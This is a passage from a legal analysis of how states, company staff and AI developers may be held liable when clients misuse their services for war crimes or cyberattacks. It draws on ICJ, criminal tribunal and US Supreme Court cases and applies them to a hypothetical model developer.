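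On 30 April 2024 the ICJ refused the urgent orders by 15 votes to 1, citing Germany's licensing rules and a steep fall in the value of new licences since October 2023. But it rejected Germany's request to dismiss the case. It also reminded all states of their obligations concerning arms transfers to parties to an armed conflict, which are meant to avoid the risk that recipients will use the arms to violate the Genocide Convention or the Geneva Conventions. It said these obligations bind Germany when it supplies arms to Israel.

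Both Nicaragua and Germany can cite the ICJ's reminder. Nicaragua can argue that a state must stop supplying arms when it cannot remove the risk, and Germany can argue that a state avoids the risk by carefully assessing each export. The ICJ did not specify how great a risk requires a state to stop supplying arms. It mentioned only arms, so nobody yet knows whether it would treat cloud services or AI models the same way.

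Germany filed formal objections in October 2025, which suspended the main proceedings, and the ICJ heard them from 7 to 10 September 2026. Germany argued that Nicaragua had not taken the proper steps before suing and that much of the claim lay outside the Court's jurisdiction, as reported by van den Berg (2026), in *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*. The United Nations (2026) transcript of Nicaragua's reply shows what the two sides disagreed about:

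- **Existence of a dispute:** Germany says that the two states had no legal dispute when Nicaragua filed the case. Nicaragua replies that in January 2024 Germany had publicly called the genocide allegations against Israel baseless, and that Nicaragua had taken the opposite side weeks before it sued.
- **Dates:** Germany has accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction only for events after 30 April 2008, and says that many of the claims concern a situation that began earlier. Nicaragua answers that each German act it complains of stands alone and that the older events are background.
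- **Racial discrimination:** Germany denies that the ICJ can hear claims under the treaty against racial discrimination. Nicaragua says that the treaty's conditions do not bar them.
- **Israel's absence:** Germany calls Israel an indispensable party. Nicaragua says that it wants a ruling on Germany alone, which would not bind Israel, and that Israel is free to join the case.

Nicaragua also used the hearing to attack Germany's record. Its agent said Germany had approved arms exports to Israel worth about €1.15 billion between April 2024 and June 2026, and that a halt announced in August 2025 lasted only until November. Nicaragua says Germany relies on Israel's assurances that it will use the equipment lawfully. Goldmann (2026) observes in *Empty Promises* that the arguments went well beyond admissibility.

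The objection that Israel is absent from the case matters most to other supplier states. The rule against judging an absent state can block claims under Article 16, and it threatens any claim of complicity. A claim of failure to prevent may be less vulnerable, depending on when a state breaches the duty. In 2007 the ICJ said that the duty to act begins with the risk, but that a state is responsible only if genocide then occurs. On that view, a judgment against Germany would need a finding about Israel. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the Court as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If a serious risk is enough, Nicaragua has a better answer to the objection, and victims of a client's conduct could challenge a supplier state earlier. Nicaragua's answer is stronger still for a failure to assess risks under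 Common Article 1, because a state can fail to make the assessment whether or not a violation follows.

In September van den Berg reported that a ruling on jurisdiction was expected before the end of 2026. If the case goes ahead, a final judgment will take years. South Africa's separate case, which accuses Israel itself of genocide, will probably not be heard in full until late 2029.

### Harm that starts on a state's territory

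Neither treaty duty is likely to help the hospitals in the hacking variant of the example contract, since the hackers are not committing genocide or taking part in a war. Customary law on the use of territory fits better, because it covers private wrongdoers and applies in peacetime.

The leading case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, because Albania kept a close watch on the channel. Albania should have warned approaching ships but did nothing. The ICJ described a general obligation on states: none may "knowingly" let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. Albania had to pay compensation, although someone else may well have laid the mines.

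Later rulings explain how much effort a state must make. In 2005 the ICJ rejected Uganda's complaint that Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels on its soil. The court found that Zaire's failure to act against the rebels did not amount to toleration, because they operated in remote mountains where it had little control. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over river pollution, the ICJ said that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them and supervise private operators. A chamber of the law of the sea tribunal added in 2011 that the standard can rise as knowledge improves and is stricter for riskier activities.

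The ICJ applied this approach to climate change in its July 2025 opinion. It held unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard is stringent. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies, even though their emissions are not its own acts. State H's relationship to D is very similar, but the opinion concerns environmental harm and can hardly be read as deciding how states must regulate AI.

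Governments disagree about how far the duty applies online. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts involving information technology, but it presented this as a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding law. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule. It would still need to explain why a general rule about territory should not cover computers, since the reasoning in *Corfu Channel* did not depend on the type of weapon.

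A private gang also raises a technical difficulty, because many of the rights one state holds against another can be violated only by a state. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, deals with this by requiring that the operation would have been unlawful if a state had carried it out. It also requires serious consequences for the target state. An attack that disables hospitals abroad would probably meet both conditions, while the theft of a few passwords would not.

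### Does a model in State H's data centre use State H's territory?

In *Corfu Channel* the mines lay in Albanian waters, but the hackers may never enter State H. They send prompts from another country, and D's servers return text or code.

The best argument for treating this as use of State H's territory is that the servers are physically located there, consume its electricity and perform the work that the hackers need. State H's officials can also order D to switch off the account more directly than any other government can. Lawyers have debated whether hostile data passing through a country's cables counts as use of its territory, but D's servers do more than transmit data.

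State H can argue, however, that the harmful act happens elsewhere. If the model writes code and the hackers run it from their own computers, the servers in State H have supplied knowledge, as a library might. If every request to a server counted, a state with many data centres would have to monitor a large share of the world's computing.

The library comparison works for a single question about how a hospital network operates. It fails when the model spends several days testing passwords, reading stolen files and choosing each next step. It fails completely if D also hosts the software that carries out the model's instructions, because the intrusion then comes from within State H.

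| How the hackers use the model | Is it use of State H's territory? |
|---|---|
| D's servers in State H run the model and send the attack commands | Yes |
| D's servers in State H produce code that the hackers run elsewhere | Arguable, and more convincing if the help is continuous |
| D is based in State H, but its servers are in another state | Not physically, though State H still has jurisdiction over D |
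| The hackers run downloaded weights on computers abroad | No, once they have the file |

When the servers are abroad, State H's critics could still rely on the environmental cases, whose wording covers activities under a state's jurisdiction as well as those on its territory. D's managers make their decisions in State H and must obey its courts. The state hosting the servers may also have a duty of its own, even if it knows nothing about D's clients.

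No court seems to have ruled on any of this. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in March 2026 that responsibility for AI-enabled cyber operations should depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, because intention is hard to reconstruct from an opaque system. Marques discusses operations that states run themselves. Applying this test to State H would go beyond *Corfu Channel*, in which the ICJ spoke of a state that "knowingly" allows the use of its territory. A state can foresee that some criminals will misuse a popular model even if it doesn't know about a particular group and its targets.

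The same duty could in principle cover State M's air strikes if the intelligence unit ranked the calls on servers in State H, but it would protect only the rights of other states. A neighbour bombed by State M could complain that State H had let its territory be used against it. If State M bombed its own citizens in a civil war, however, the strikes might not violate any other state's rights, and the victims' best argument would be Common Article 1.

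In the hacking case, State H's officials could have read the press report in month 6 and asked D about the account. They might reply that no law allowed them to demand an answer or order D to close the account. Britain offered a similar defence after the American Civil War, during which private British shipyards had built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. Arbitrators held in 1872, under rules the two governments had agreed for the case, that Britain had failed to use due diligence and that the inadequacy of its own laws was no excuse. Britain paid the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold.

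## When a supplier's staff can be criminal accomplices

Criminal law can apply directly to a supplier, unlike the *Alabama* arbitration, in which the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay but had no power over the shipbuilders. A person who helps another commit a crime may be guilty of aiding and abetting it, and courts have applied that rule to business people since the trials after the Second World War. The most relevant international crimes are war crimes, which are serious breaches of IHL by individuals, and crimes against humanity, such as murder or torture during a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

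### Who can face charges

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only individuals. If it had jurisdiction over the strikes in the example contract, its prosecutor could charge Developer D's chief executive, a sales manager or an engineer, but not D itself. It would normally have jurisdiction only if the strikes hit the territory of a member state or the accused was a citizen of one.

National law usually determines whether a company can be liable for conduct in armed conflict, as Gauld notes in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* (2025). France and the Netherlands can prosecute a company for complicity in international crimes. Germany does not hold companies criminally liable. Swedish courts can fine a company and confiscate its profits when its managers commit crimes in the course of its business.

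Accomplice liability also requires that the conduct the supplier assisted was an international crime. The example contract assumes that State M's strikes broke IHL, but a state can break IHL through carelessness, while a war crime requires a guilty mind. Just Security's *State Responsibility for Assisting Armed Groups* notes that aiding and abetting does not necessarily apply to unlawful conduct that falls short of an international crime. If State M's officers honestly believed the ranking and mistook a family home for a command post, there may be no war crime for D's staff to have aided. The rest of this section therefore assumes that at least one officer knowingly attacked civilians.

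The ICC prosecutor's office says it is ready to pursue "both the perpetrators and the facilitators" of cyber-enabled crimes, GMA Network reported. On 3 December 2025 the office issued a policy on such crimes, which the American Society of International Law describes as the first major response by an international prosecuting authority to new technologies. The policy does not bind the judges, who would still apply the ordinary rules on accomplices.

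### A substantial effect on the crime

Aiding and abetting has a conduct element (what the accused did) and a mental element (what the accused knew or wanted). Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, takes the conduct element from the case law of the tribunals for Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, but the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need not prove that the crime would have failed without it. The helper need not have agreed on anything with the perpetrator, and may have acted long before the crime and far from it. Coco infers that a weapon system's developer could be responsible even if far removed from its use.

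The ICC's threshold for assistance is less certain. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists", and it expressly includes providing the means for a crime. In 2016 an ICC trial chamber held that the help need not reach any particular level, and Rethinking SLIC's *The easy way out* reads the statute the same way. Coco cites persuasive reasons for requiring a substantial effect at the ICC too. Even without that threshold, a supplier would be hard to convict there, because the statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

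A state may be complicit under Article 16 for giving less help than would make a person a criminal accomplice. Just Security reads the ILC's commentary as requiring only a modest contribution, while Moynihan requires a significant one, which would make the difference between the two standards smaller. On the Just Security reading, State H's payment guarantee could make the state complicit even if the official who signed it had committed no crime.

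### The dispute over "specific direction"

An army that fights lawfully on most days may use the same weapons to commit crimes on others. In 2013 and 2014, international judges disagreed about whether someone who supplies such an army from a distance can be an accomplice to its crimes.

Momčilo Perišić was chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff during the Bosnian war and oversaw the supply of weapons, ammunition and officers to the Bosnian Serb army. In 2011 trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced him to 27 years in prison, mainly for aiding crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. The appeals judges acquitted him in February 2013. They held that aid makes someone an accomplice only if it is "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that support for the recipient's general war effort is not enough. Prosecutors must prove this direction when the helper is far from the scene, though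 it will often be obvious when the helper is present. The evidence against Perišić was consistent with an attempt to help an ally fight a war.

Seven months later the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected this test, finding no requirement of specific direction in customary law. They upheld the 50-year sentence of Charles Taylor, who as president of Liberia had supplied arms and ammunition to rebels in Sierra Leone who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians. In January 2014 a differently composed appeals bench at the Yugoslavia tribunal agreed in *Šainović*, a case about crimes in Kosovo, and expressly rejected the approach in *Perišić*. The tribunal still refused to reopen Perišić's acquittal. In 2015 it ordered the retrial of two Serbian security officials, partly because the trial judges had required specific direction.

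*Taylor* and *Šainović* are therefore the better guide to customary law, although *Perišić* addressed a real problem. Without some limit, an official who arms an ally with a mixed record could face prison for crimes that nobody in the official's government wanted. But requiring that help be specifically directed at the crimes is very generous to suppliers of general-purpose AI. A model that can translate, summarise and plan always has lawful uses, so a developer could nearly always claim to have directed its help at those.

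Even where courts reject the specific direction requirement, not every supplier is an accomplice. The trial judges in *Taylor* found that terrorising civilians was part of how the rebels waged war, so it was fairly easy to connect military supplies with crimes. If State M's army fights mostly within the law, prosecutors must show that D's service had a substantial effect on the unlawful strikes, not just on the army's efficiency.

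### Suppliers who have faced prosecution

The first of these cases concerned Zyklon B, a cyanide product made to kill lice and other vermin. Bruno Tesch's firm in Hamburg supplied it to the SS for concentration camps including Auschwitz, which used it for disinfection and for mass murder. At a British military trial in March 1946, a former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described a proposal to kill Jews with the gas. The prosecution did not have the report itself. The court sentenced Tesch to death, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, who had run the firm during Tesch's frequent absences.

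The court acquitted a third man, the firm's technician Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had explained that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew about the gas's use, if he could neither influence nor prevent its supply to Auschwitz. This limit matters for large technology companies, where many employees may learn something about a client without having any say over the account.

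Supplying the same gas did not always lead to a conviction. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben who sat on the supervisory body of Degesch, the firm that controlled the Zyklon B business. It accepted that Degesch had supplied large quantities to the SS, but would not infer from the size of the orders that the directors knew about the killings.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile makers use the chemical in dyeing, and van Anraat said he thought Iraq wanted it for that purpose. Iraq made mustard gas with it and used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Trade records and evidence about Iraq's weapons programme connected his deliveries to the attacks. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because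 it was not satisfied that he knew of any genocidal intent. After appeals, his sentence was 16 and a half years.

In both convictions the perpetrators used up the goods in committing the crime. A surveillance system, by contrast, can process millions of harmless messages and then lead the police to a dissident. The French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya an internet interception system called Eagle. Journalists found the company's materials in an abandoned surveillance centre in Tripoli in 2011, and Libyan victims told French investigators that interrogators had confronted them with their own messages. Nexa, a company founded by former Amesys managers, sold a similar system to Egypt. In 2021 investigating judges in Paris charged both companies and several executives, Amesys with complicity in torture and Nexa with complicity in torture and enforced disappearance.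 An appeal court annulled the charges against Nexa and its executives in 2022 but allowed the case against Amesys to continue.

These charges meant the judges saw serious or consistent evidence, which is much less than a conviction. They are still the closest precedent for AI, because the alleged help was selecting people by searching their communications. State M's intelligence unit did something very similar when it ranked intercepted calls.

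Two other proceedings concern companies that did business in a war zone. The cement maker Lafarge kept its Syrian factory running in 2013 and 2014 by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. In 2021 France's highest court held that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity without sharing the perpetrators' aims, even if it acts only to continue its business. In January 2024 the same court let the complicity charge against Lafarge stand. A Paris court heard a separate case for financing terrorism in November and December 2025 and set 13 April 2026 for its judgment. That trial did not decide the complicity charge. In the United States, Lafarge pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about 778 million dollars.

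Swedish prosecutors charged Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, two former leaders of the oil company Lundin, with complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They allege that the company asked the Sudanese government to secure its exploration area even though the two men knew that the army would attack civilians to do so, or were indifferent to that fact. Both men deny the charges. The trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023, with hearings planned into 2026. The alleged complicity consists of encouraging the operations, not supplying equipment for them, so the case more closely parallels that of a company that lobbies a government than one that sells it software.

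### How lawyers apply these rules to AI

No court appears to have convicted anyone for supplying an AI model to a client that committed an international crime, so what follows is analysis and proposal, much of it about systems built for targeting. *Contemporary accomplices* (Villar Orero, 2026), published on the ICRC's blog on 29 October 2026, examines whether providers of such systems could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute. A seller of a general-purpose model is a harder case than these providers. The article gives the author's own view, not the ICRC's.

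SIPRI's briefing on the military AI industry treats the accountability of companies and their staff for violations separately from the question of when they become lawful targets. An engineer who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so, but is not a criminal for that reason alone. A sales executive far from the war could be an accomplice without becoming a lawful target. The continuing support that the briefing describes also matters for accountability, because the Zyklon B and van Anraat convictions concerned deliveries of chemicals, whereas an AI supplier may still be helping its client on the day of an attack.

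Coco applies a different part of the Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(d), to a supplier who knowingly "provides or maintains an AI system" for a client that intends to use it for crime. This provision covers contributions to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the supplier need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. A supplier who wanted only to be paid could therefore be guilty, even if ordinary aiding and abetting at the ICC did not apply. But prosecutors would first have to identify a group with a shared criminal purpose. State M's defence ministry as a whole is not such a group merely because one intelligence unit committed crimes.

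Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to go further. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped to supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory under Article 25(3)(d), not as a principal perpetrator. Scharf and Bazzy compare those weapons to AI that helps soldiers identify and rank targets. They would treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold programmers, procurement officers and operators liable as accessories if they knowingly contributed to a system with a substantial risk of unlawful harm. They argue that prosecutors could then focus on each person's contribution instead of reconstructing how millions of lines of code produced a particular recommendation.

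That would solve a practical problem, since a system may have changed many times between a strike and the investigation. But it stretches *Katanga* considerably. Katanga was a local leader who knew about a planned attack by a particular group, and a programmer who knows that a system sometimes makes mistakes has much less specific knowledge. Coco also points out that accomplices need a human perpetrator, because a machine cannot form criminal intent. Calling the software a co-perpetrator does not solve this unless judges change the rule. Scharf and Bazzy also expect accessory liability to remove suppliers' incentive to stay ignorant about their systems. That seems doubtful, since an accessory still needs some knowledge and a supplier would be safer avoiding it.

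They also propose treating AI as a "digital subordinate", so that developers could be liable as commanders are for their soldiers' crimes. Under existing law, superiors are liable only for crimes committed by people under their effective control. D has no authority over State M's officers, and the power to close an account is very different from the power to discipline soldiers. Coco and other scholars reject the idea that software can be a subordinate.

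### Three kinds of supplier

The conduct element applies very differently to a company that builds a targeting system to order, an engineer who maintains a general-purpose model inside a military unit, and a developer that sells ordinary API access. In each case prosecutors would also have to prove the mental element.

| Supplier | Substantial effect on the unlawful strikes? | If a court also required specific direction |
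|---|---|---|
| Maker of a bespoke targeting system | Likely, if officers chose their victims from its output | Possible, if the design singled out civilians |
| Engineer maintaining a general model in the unit | Likely, if the engineer worked on the target ranking | Easier to infer, because the engineer works beside the users |
| Developer selling API access | Not at signing; arguable once it knows of the ranking and keeps serving it | Very unlikely |

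Opinio Juris' *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies Compared to Other Privatisation* (2026) explains that companies' decisions about the data, software architecture and interfaces of targeting systems shape what soldiers see and which targets they consider, though these decisions are not direct uses of force. If a company's engineers set the system to score every adult man in a district as a fighter, and officers attack the men it lists, the engineers' work has a substantial effect on the crime. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who are legitimate targets in modern armed conflicts* reports the argument that Palantir and similar companies are part of the "targeting architecture" and not neutral providers of infrastructure. If correct, this argument shows only how close a company is to military operations. Finding targets is lawful, so prosecutors would need evidence about particular strikes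 and about what the staff knew. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, sees limited scope for individual responsibility if nobody understood that the system was mistaking civilians for fighters.

A technician working inside the client's unit may face the greatest risk of criminal liability, although the model was not built for war. Suppose D sends a technician to State M's intelligence unit to keep the model running on its isolated network. Installing a routine security patch has no clear link to a particular strike, but rewriting the instructions that rank intercepted calls, or restoring the ranking after a failure so that officers can finish a target list, contributes directly to the selection of victims. Because the technician works alongside the perpetrators, judges could find specific direction more easily than in *Perišić*. Drosihn's acquittal would be of little use to the defence,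 since he had no influence over the supply of gas, while the technician personally provides the assistance. A prosecutor would have to prove what the technician did, which is difficult when several people share access to the system and change it every week.

Ordinary API access covers a wider range of conduct, and whether it can make staff accomplices changes over time. When D opened the ministry's account for translation and logistics, nobody at D contributed substantially to any crime. After the press report in month 6, the account may have been helping to rank targets, but D's managers may not have known whether the report was true. From month 9, D's own monitoring matched the report. If an executive then decided to keep the account open and the unit used it to select the people it attacked in month 10, a prosecutor could argue that D's servers had a substantial effect on the strikes.

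The defence would reply that the unit could have switched to another developer's model in an afternoon. As with state complicity, that does not automatically defeat the charge, and it is a stronger argument when the charge is based on general office tools than when it is based on the ranking itself. The defence could also argue that the executive only failed to act. Coco accepts that an omission can count as aid, but tribunals have generally required a legal duty to act before convicting someone for one. Prosecutors would therefore argue that the executive chose to continue a service, preferably with evidence of a renewal or of a manager who overruled a recommendation to suspend the account.

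The analyst who first reported the flag to management is unlikely to be prosecuted. If the analyst could not close the account, their position is similar to Drosihn's, whatever they knew. A sales manager who learned of the ranking and then arranged extra computing capacity for the intelligence unit would be in a much weaker position.

The hackers in the variant of the example are probably committing ordinary crimes, not international ones, because they break into hospital networks for money and outside an armed conflict. If so, the ICC would have no jurisdiction. If D's staff knowingly kept the account open, State H's prosecutors could consider charges under its law on accomplices to computer crime, and the dispute about specific direction would matter only if that law had a similar requirement.

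## Civil suits by victims against a supplier

Victims can sue Developer D for damages, though they cannot force a prosecutor to charge its staff. A civil court can order the company to pay even in countries that do not prosecute companies, and the standard of proof is usually lower than in a criminal trial. For decades, many foreign victims of human rights abuses brought such suits in US federal courts. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court closed the best-known route for these claims, in a case about surveillance technology.

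### *Cisco v. Doe*

The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, and relatives of followers who had disappeared. They alleged that Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment, had designed much of the Golden Shield, a system for finding and tracking Falun Gong members. According to the allegations described in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court, Chinese engineers lacked the skills to build the system, so Cisco promised to tailor one to the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers in San Jose then allegedly built tools that recognised members by their internet activity, and kept supporting and upgrading them. Officials allegedly used the data, including details about relatives, to make detainees renounce their beliefs under torture. These claims have not gone to trial,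 and Cisco has long denied customising its products for repression.

The plaintiffs sued in 2011 under two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute (ATS) of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". It does not list these wrongs, and in *Sosa* (2004) the Supreme Court left judges limited discretion to recognise new claims. The Torture Victim Protection Act (TVPA) of 1991 allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under a foreign state's authority. One plaintiff, a US citizen, sued two Cisco executives under it. A district court dismissed the whole case in 2014. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived most of it and held that both statutes allow claims for aiding and abetting.

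The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 June 2026. It held by 6 votes to 3 that judges may not create new claims under the ATS for violations of international law. The ruling bars new ATS claims for torture, and therefore for aiding torture. The Court also held, by 8 votes to 1, that the TVPA does not cover aiding and abetting.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two main reasons for the ruling on the Alien Tort Statute (ATS). First, these suits affect foreign policy even when the defendant is American, because judges must examine what a foreign government did. Second, Congress, not the courts, decides who may sue for damages. Under rulings made since *Sosa*, judges may not create a claim if there is even one sound reason to think that Congress might hesitate, and Barrett found such a reason in every ATS case. On the Torture Victim Protection Act, she wrote that subjecting people to torture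 means causing them to undergo it, while an accomplice may be several steps removed from the torturer.

Sotomayor replied that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. Legal opinions from the 1790s, including one by Thomas Jefferson, show that early officials thought the ATS covered wrongs such as plunder and abduction. Judges could weigh foreign policy case by case, and here Congress and successive presidents had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, while China had not objected to the suit. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with her about the ATS, but she alone would have held that, under the TVPA, a company that equips a torture chamber "subjects" its victims to torture. The dissent's one strong point is that the majority left in place the three claims that lawyers recognised in 1789 (piracy, attacks on ambassadors and breaches of safe conduct), although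 the statute does not mention those either.

Both holdings concern who may sue, and the majority did not hold that a company may lawfully help a government to torture people. Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law forbids the alleged abuses and recognises liability for aiding them. Congress could restore both kinds of claim by statute. The practical effect is still considerable. ATS plaintiffs rarely won at trial, but some obtained settlements worth millions of dollars, and White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* says such settlements may become rarer.

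If State H is not the United States, D's legal exposure has fallen little, because the US Supreme Court had already barred Alien Tort Statute (ATS) suits against foreign companies in 2018.

### What remains in the United States

American law firms have warned companies not to become complacent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* predicts that litigation risk will move to other federal statutes, state tort law and foreign law. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) lists similar routes for lawsuits, including the Anti-Terrorism Act and a statute on human trafficking.

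Tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury, is mostly state law in the United States, and it can apply to injuries abroad. Just Security's *Justice After Alien Tort Statute* traces this to a 1774 English case and the "transitory tort" doctrine, under which a personal injury claim can follow the defendant to another country. A state's courts can generally hear any claim against a company headquartered there. However, the judge must still decide which country's law applies, and the time limit for suing may be only two or three years.

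The *Cisco* plaintiffs are trying to continue with state-law claims, and the parties have filed new briefs in the Ninth Circuit on whether such claims can stay in federal court under the ATS, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*. Men whom guards had tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had won a 42-million-dollar verdict against CACI, a contractor that supplied interrogators to the US military, but another appeals court overturned it after *Cisco*.

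Victims have recently won damages in American courts by suing under foreign law. EarthRights, an organisation that represents victims in such cases, points to two verdicts. In 2024 a Florida jury, applying Colombian law, ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay about 38 million dollars to families of people murdered by paramilitaries it had financed. In October 2025 a New York jury, applying Swiss law, awarded more than 20 million dollars to three Sudanese refugees because the French bank BNP Paribas had given Sudan's government access to the US financial system while that government persecuted civilians. BNP said it would appeal. The BNP case is a useful precedent for D's victims, since banking is also a general service with mostly lawful uses.

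### Why general supply was not enough

The Anti-Terrorism Act, unlike the TVPA, expressly allows claims for aiding and abetting. *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) involved such a claim, brought after a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub for Islamic State. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group was recruiting on their platforms and did too little to remove it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew they played some part in the group's activities, but they had not knowingly given substantial help to this attack. Nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan it or that the group had received special treatment. The family also identified no duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for illegal ends.

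The judgment considers knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. It also allows that someone's role in a criminal enterprise can be so systematic that they are liable for every crime the enterprise commits. Its model is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman had kept the accounts of the burglar she lived with and typed letters for the sale of stolen goods. She was held liable when he killed a homeowner, although she was not there and had not known he would kill anyone. These services were ordinary, but she had provided them for years to a man who did no business except crime.

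Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same ideas to physical products in *Mexico v. Smith Wesson* (2025). Mexico had sued Smith & Wesson and other American gun makers, alleging they knew some dealers sold guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. The Court held that an ordinary merchant does not become liable merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods, and that a failure to act rarely counts as aiding unless some other rule required action. The judges had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular sales, the makers sold through distributors they did not control, and they had not treated the illegal dealers differently from the others.

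In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that an internet provider's knowledge that customers will infringe copyright is not enough to make it liable. Music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices that particular connections were being used for piracy, and a jury had awarded them a billion dollars. Under the Court's rule, the provider must intend the infringement, which a plaintiff can show only if the provider encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it. The rule applies to copyright, not personal injury, but Ronald Mann, writing on SCOTUSblog the day after the decision, expected lawyers to cite the case in disputes about AI.

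Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but gave a narrower reason that is more useful to D's victims. Under general tort principles, a court can treat people as intending a result if they know their actions are substantially certain to cause it. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable without wanting the shooting. Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified a household's or a university's connection but not the person using it.

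At signing, D was in a better position than the gun makers, since it had no reason to suspect this client. By month 9 its position was much worse, because it dealt directly with one named ministry, its own servers did the ranking, and the flag concerned specific traffic. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That Internet Companies Did Not Aid and Abet ISIS* notes that the judges left room for claims in which the help is more "direct, active, and substantial". D could best reply that hundreds of officials shared the account and that it could not tell which requests came from the intelligence unit, much as Cox could not identify the person behind a connection.

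### Negligence and the duty to control others

Claims for aiding and abetting require the supplier to have knowingly helped, while negligence requires only carelessness. A victim must show that the supplier owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury as a result. The harm must also have been foreseeable, but foreseeability alone does not create a duty. A person who foresees a crime, or a passer-by who watches a burglary, is generally not liable for failing to stop it.

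The main exception covers special relationships. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect the person the patient threatens. The duty arises when the therapist recognises a serious danger of violence, or should recognise it by the standards of the profession. Reasonable steps to meet it might include warning the victim or calling the police.

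The same court limited this duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a violent young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The judges held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any identifiable child.

Like the psychologist, D has private information about a dangerous client, and it could do more than he could by closing the client's account. But a therapist examines one patient at a time and is trained to judge danger, whereas D may have millions of users and no professional standard for judging which of them will kill. Courts also accepted the duty in *Tarasoff* partly because therapists already owed recognised obligations to their patients, and a software contract does not obviously create a similar relationship. The lawsuits over the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada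 should let courts consider whether an AI company owes such a duty.

Victims may do better by arguing that D carelessly supplied State M than that D failed to control it. Under the rule on negligent entrustment, someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person they know is likely to misuse it can be liable for the injury. In 2012 a Missouri mother, Janet Delana, called a gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and within hours she had killed her father. Missouri's highest court allowed Delana's negligent entrustment claim to proceed in 2016, and the shop later settled for $2.2 million.

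The phone call warned the gun shop about one customer, where before it had known only of a general risk, and the flag in month 9 did roughly the same for D. But judges developed the rule for objects such as guns and cars, and D would say that access to a remote server is not an object. D would also argue that State M's deliberate decision to attack civilians broke the chain of causation. That defence is weaker if the danger of deliberate misuse is what made continued supply careless.

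### Suits in England and the Netherlands

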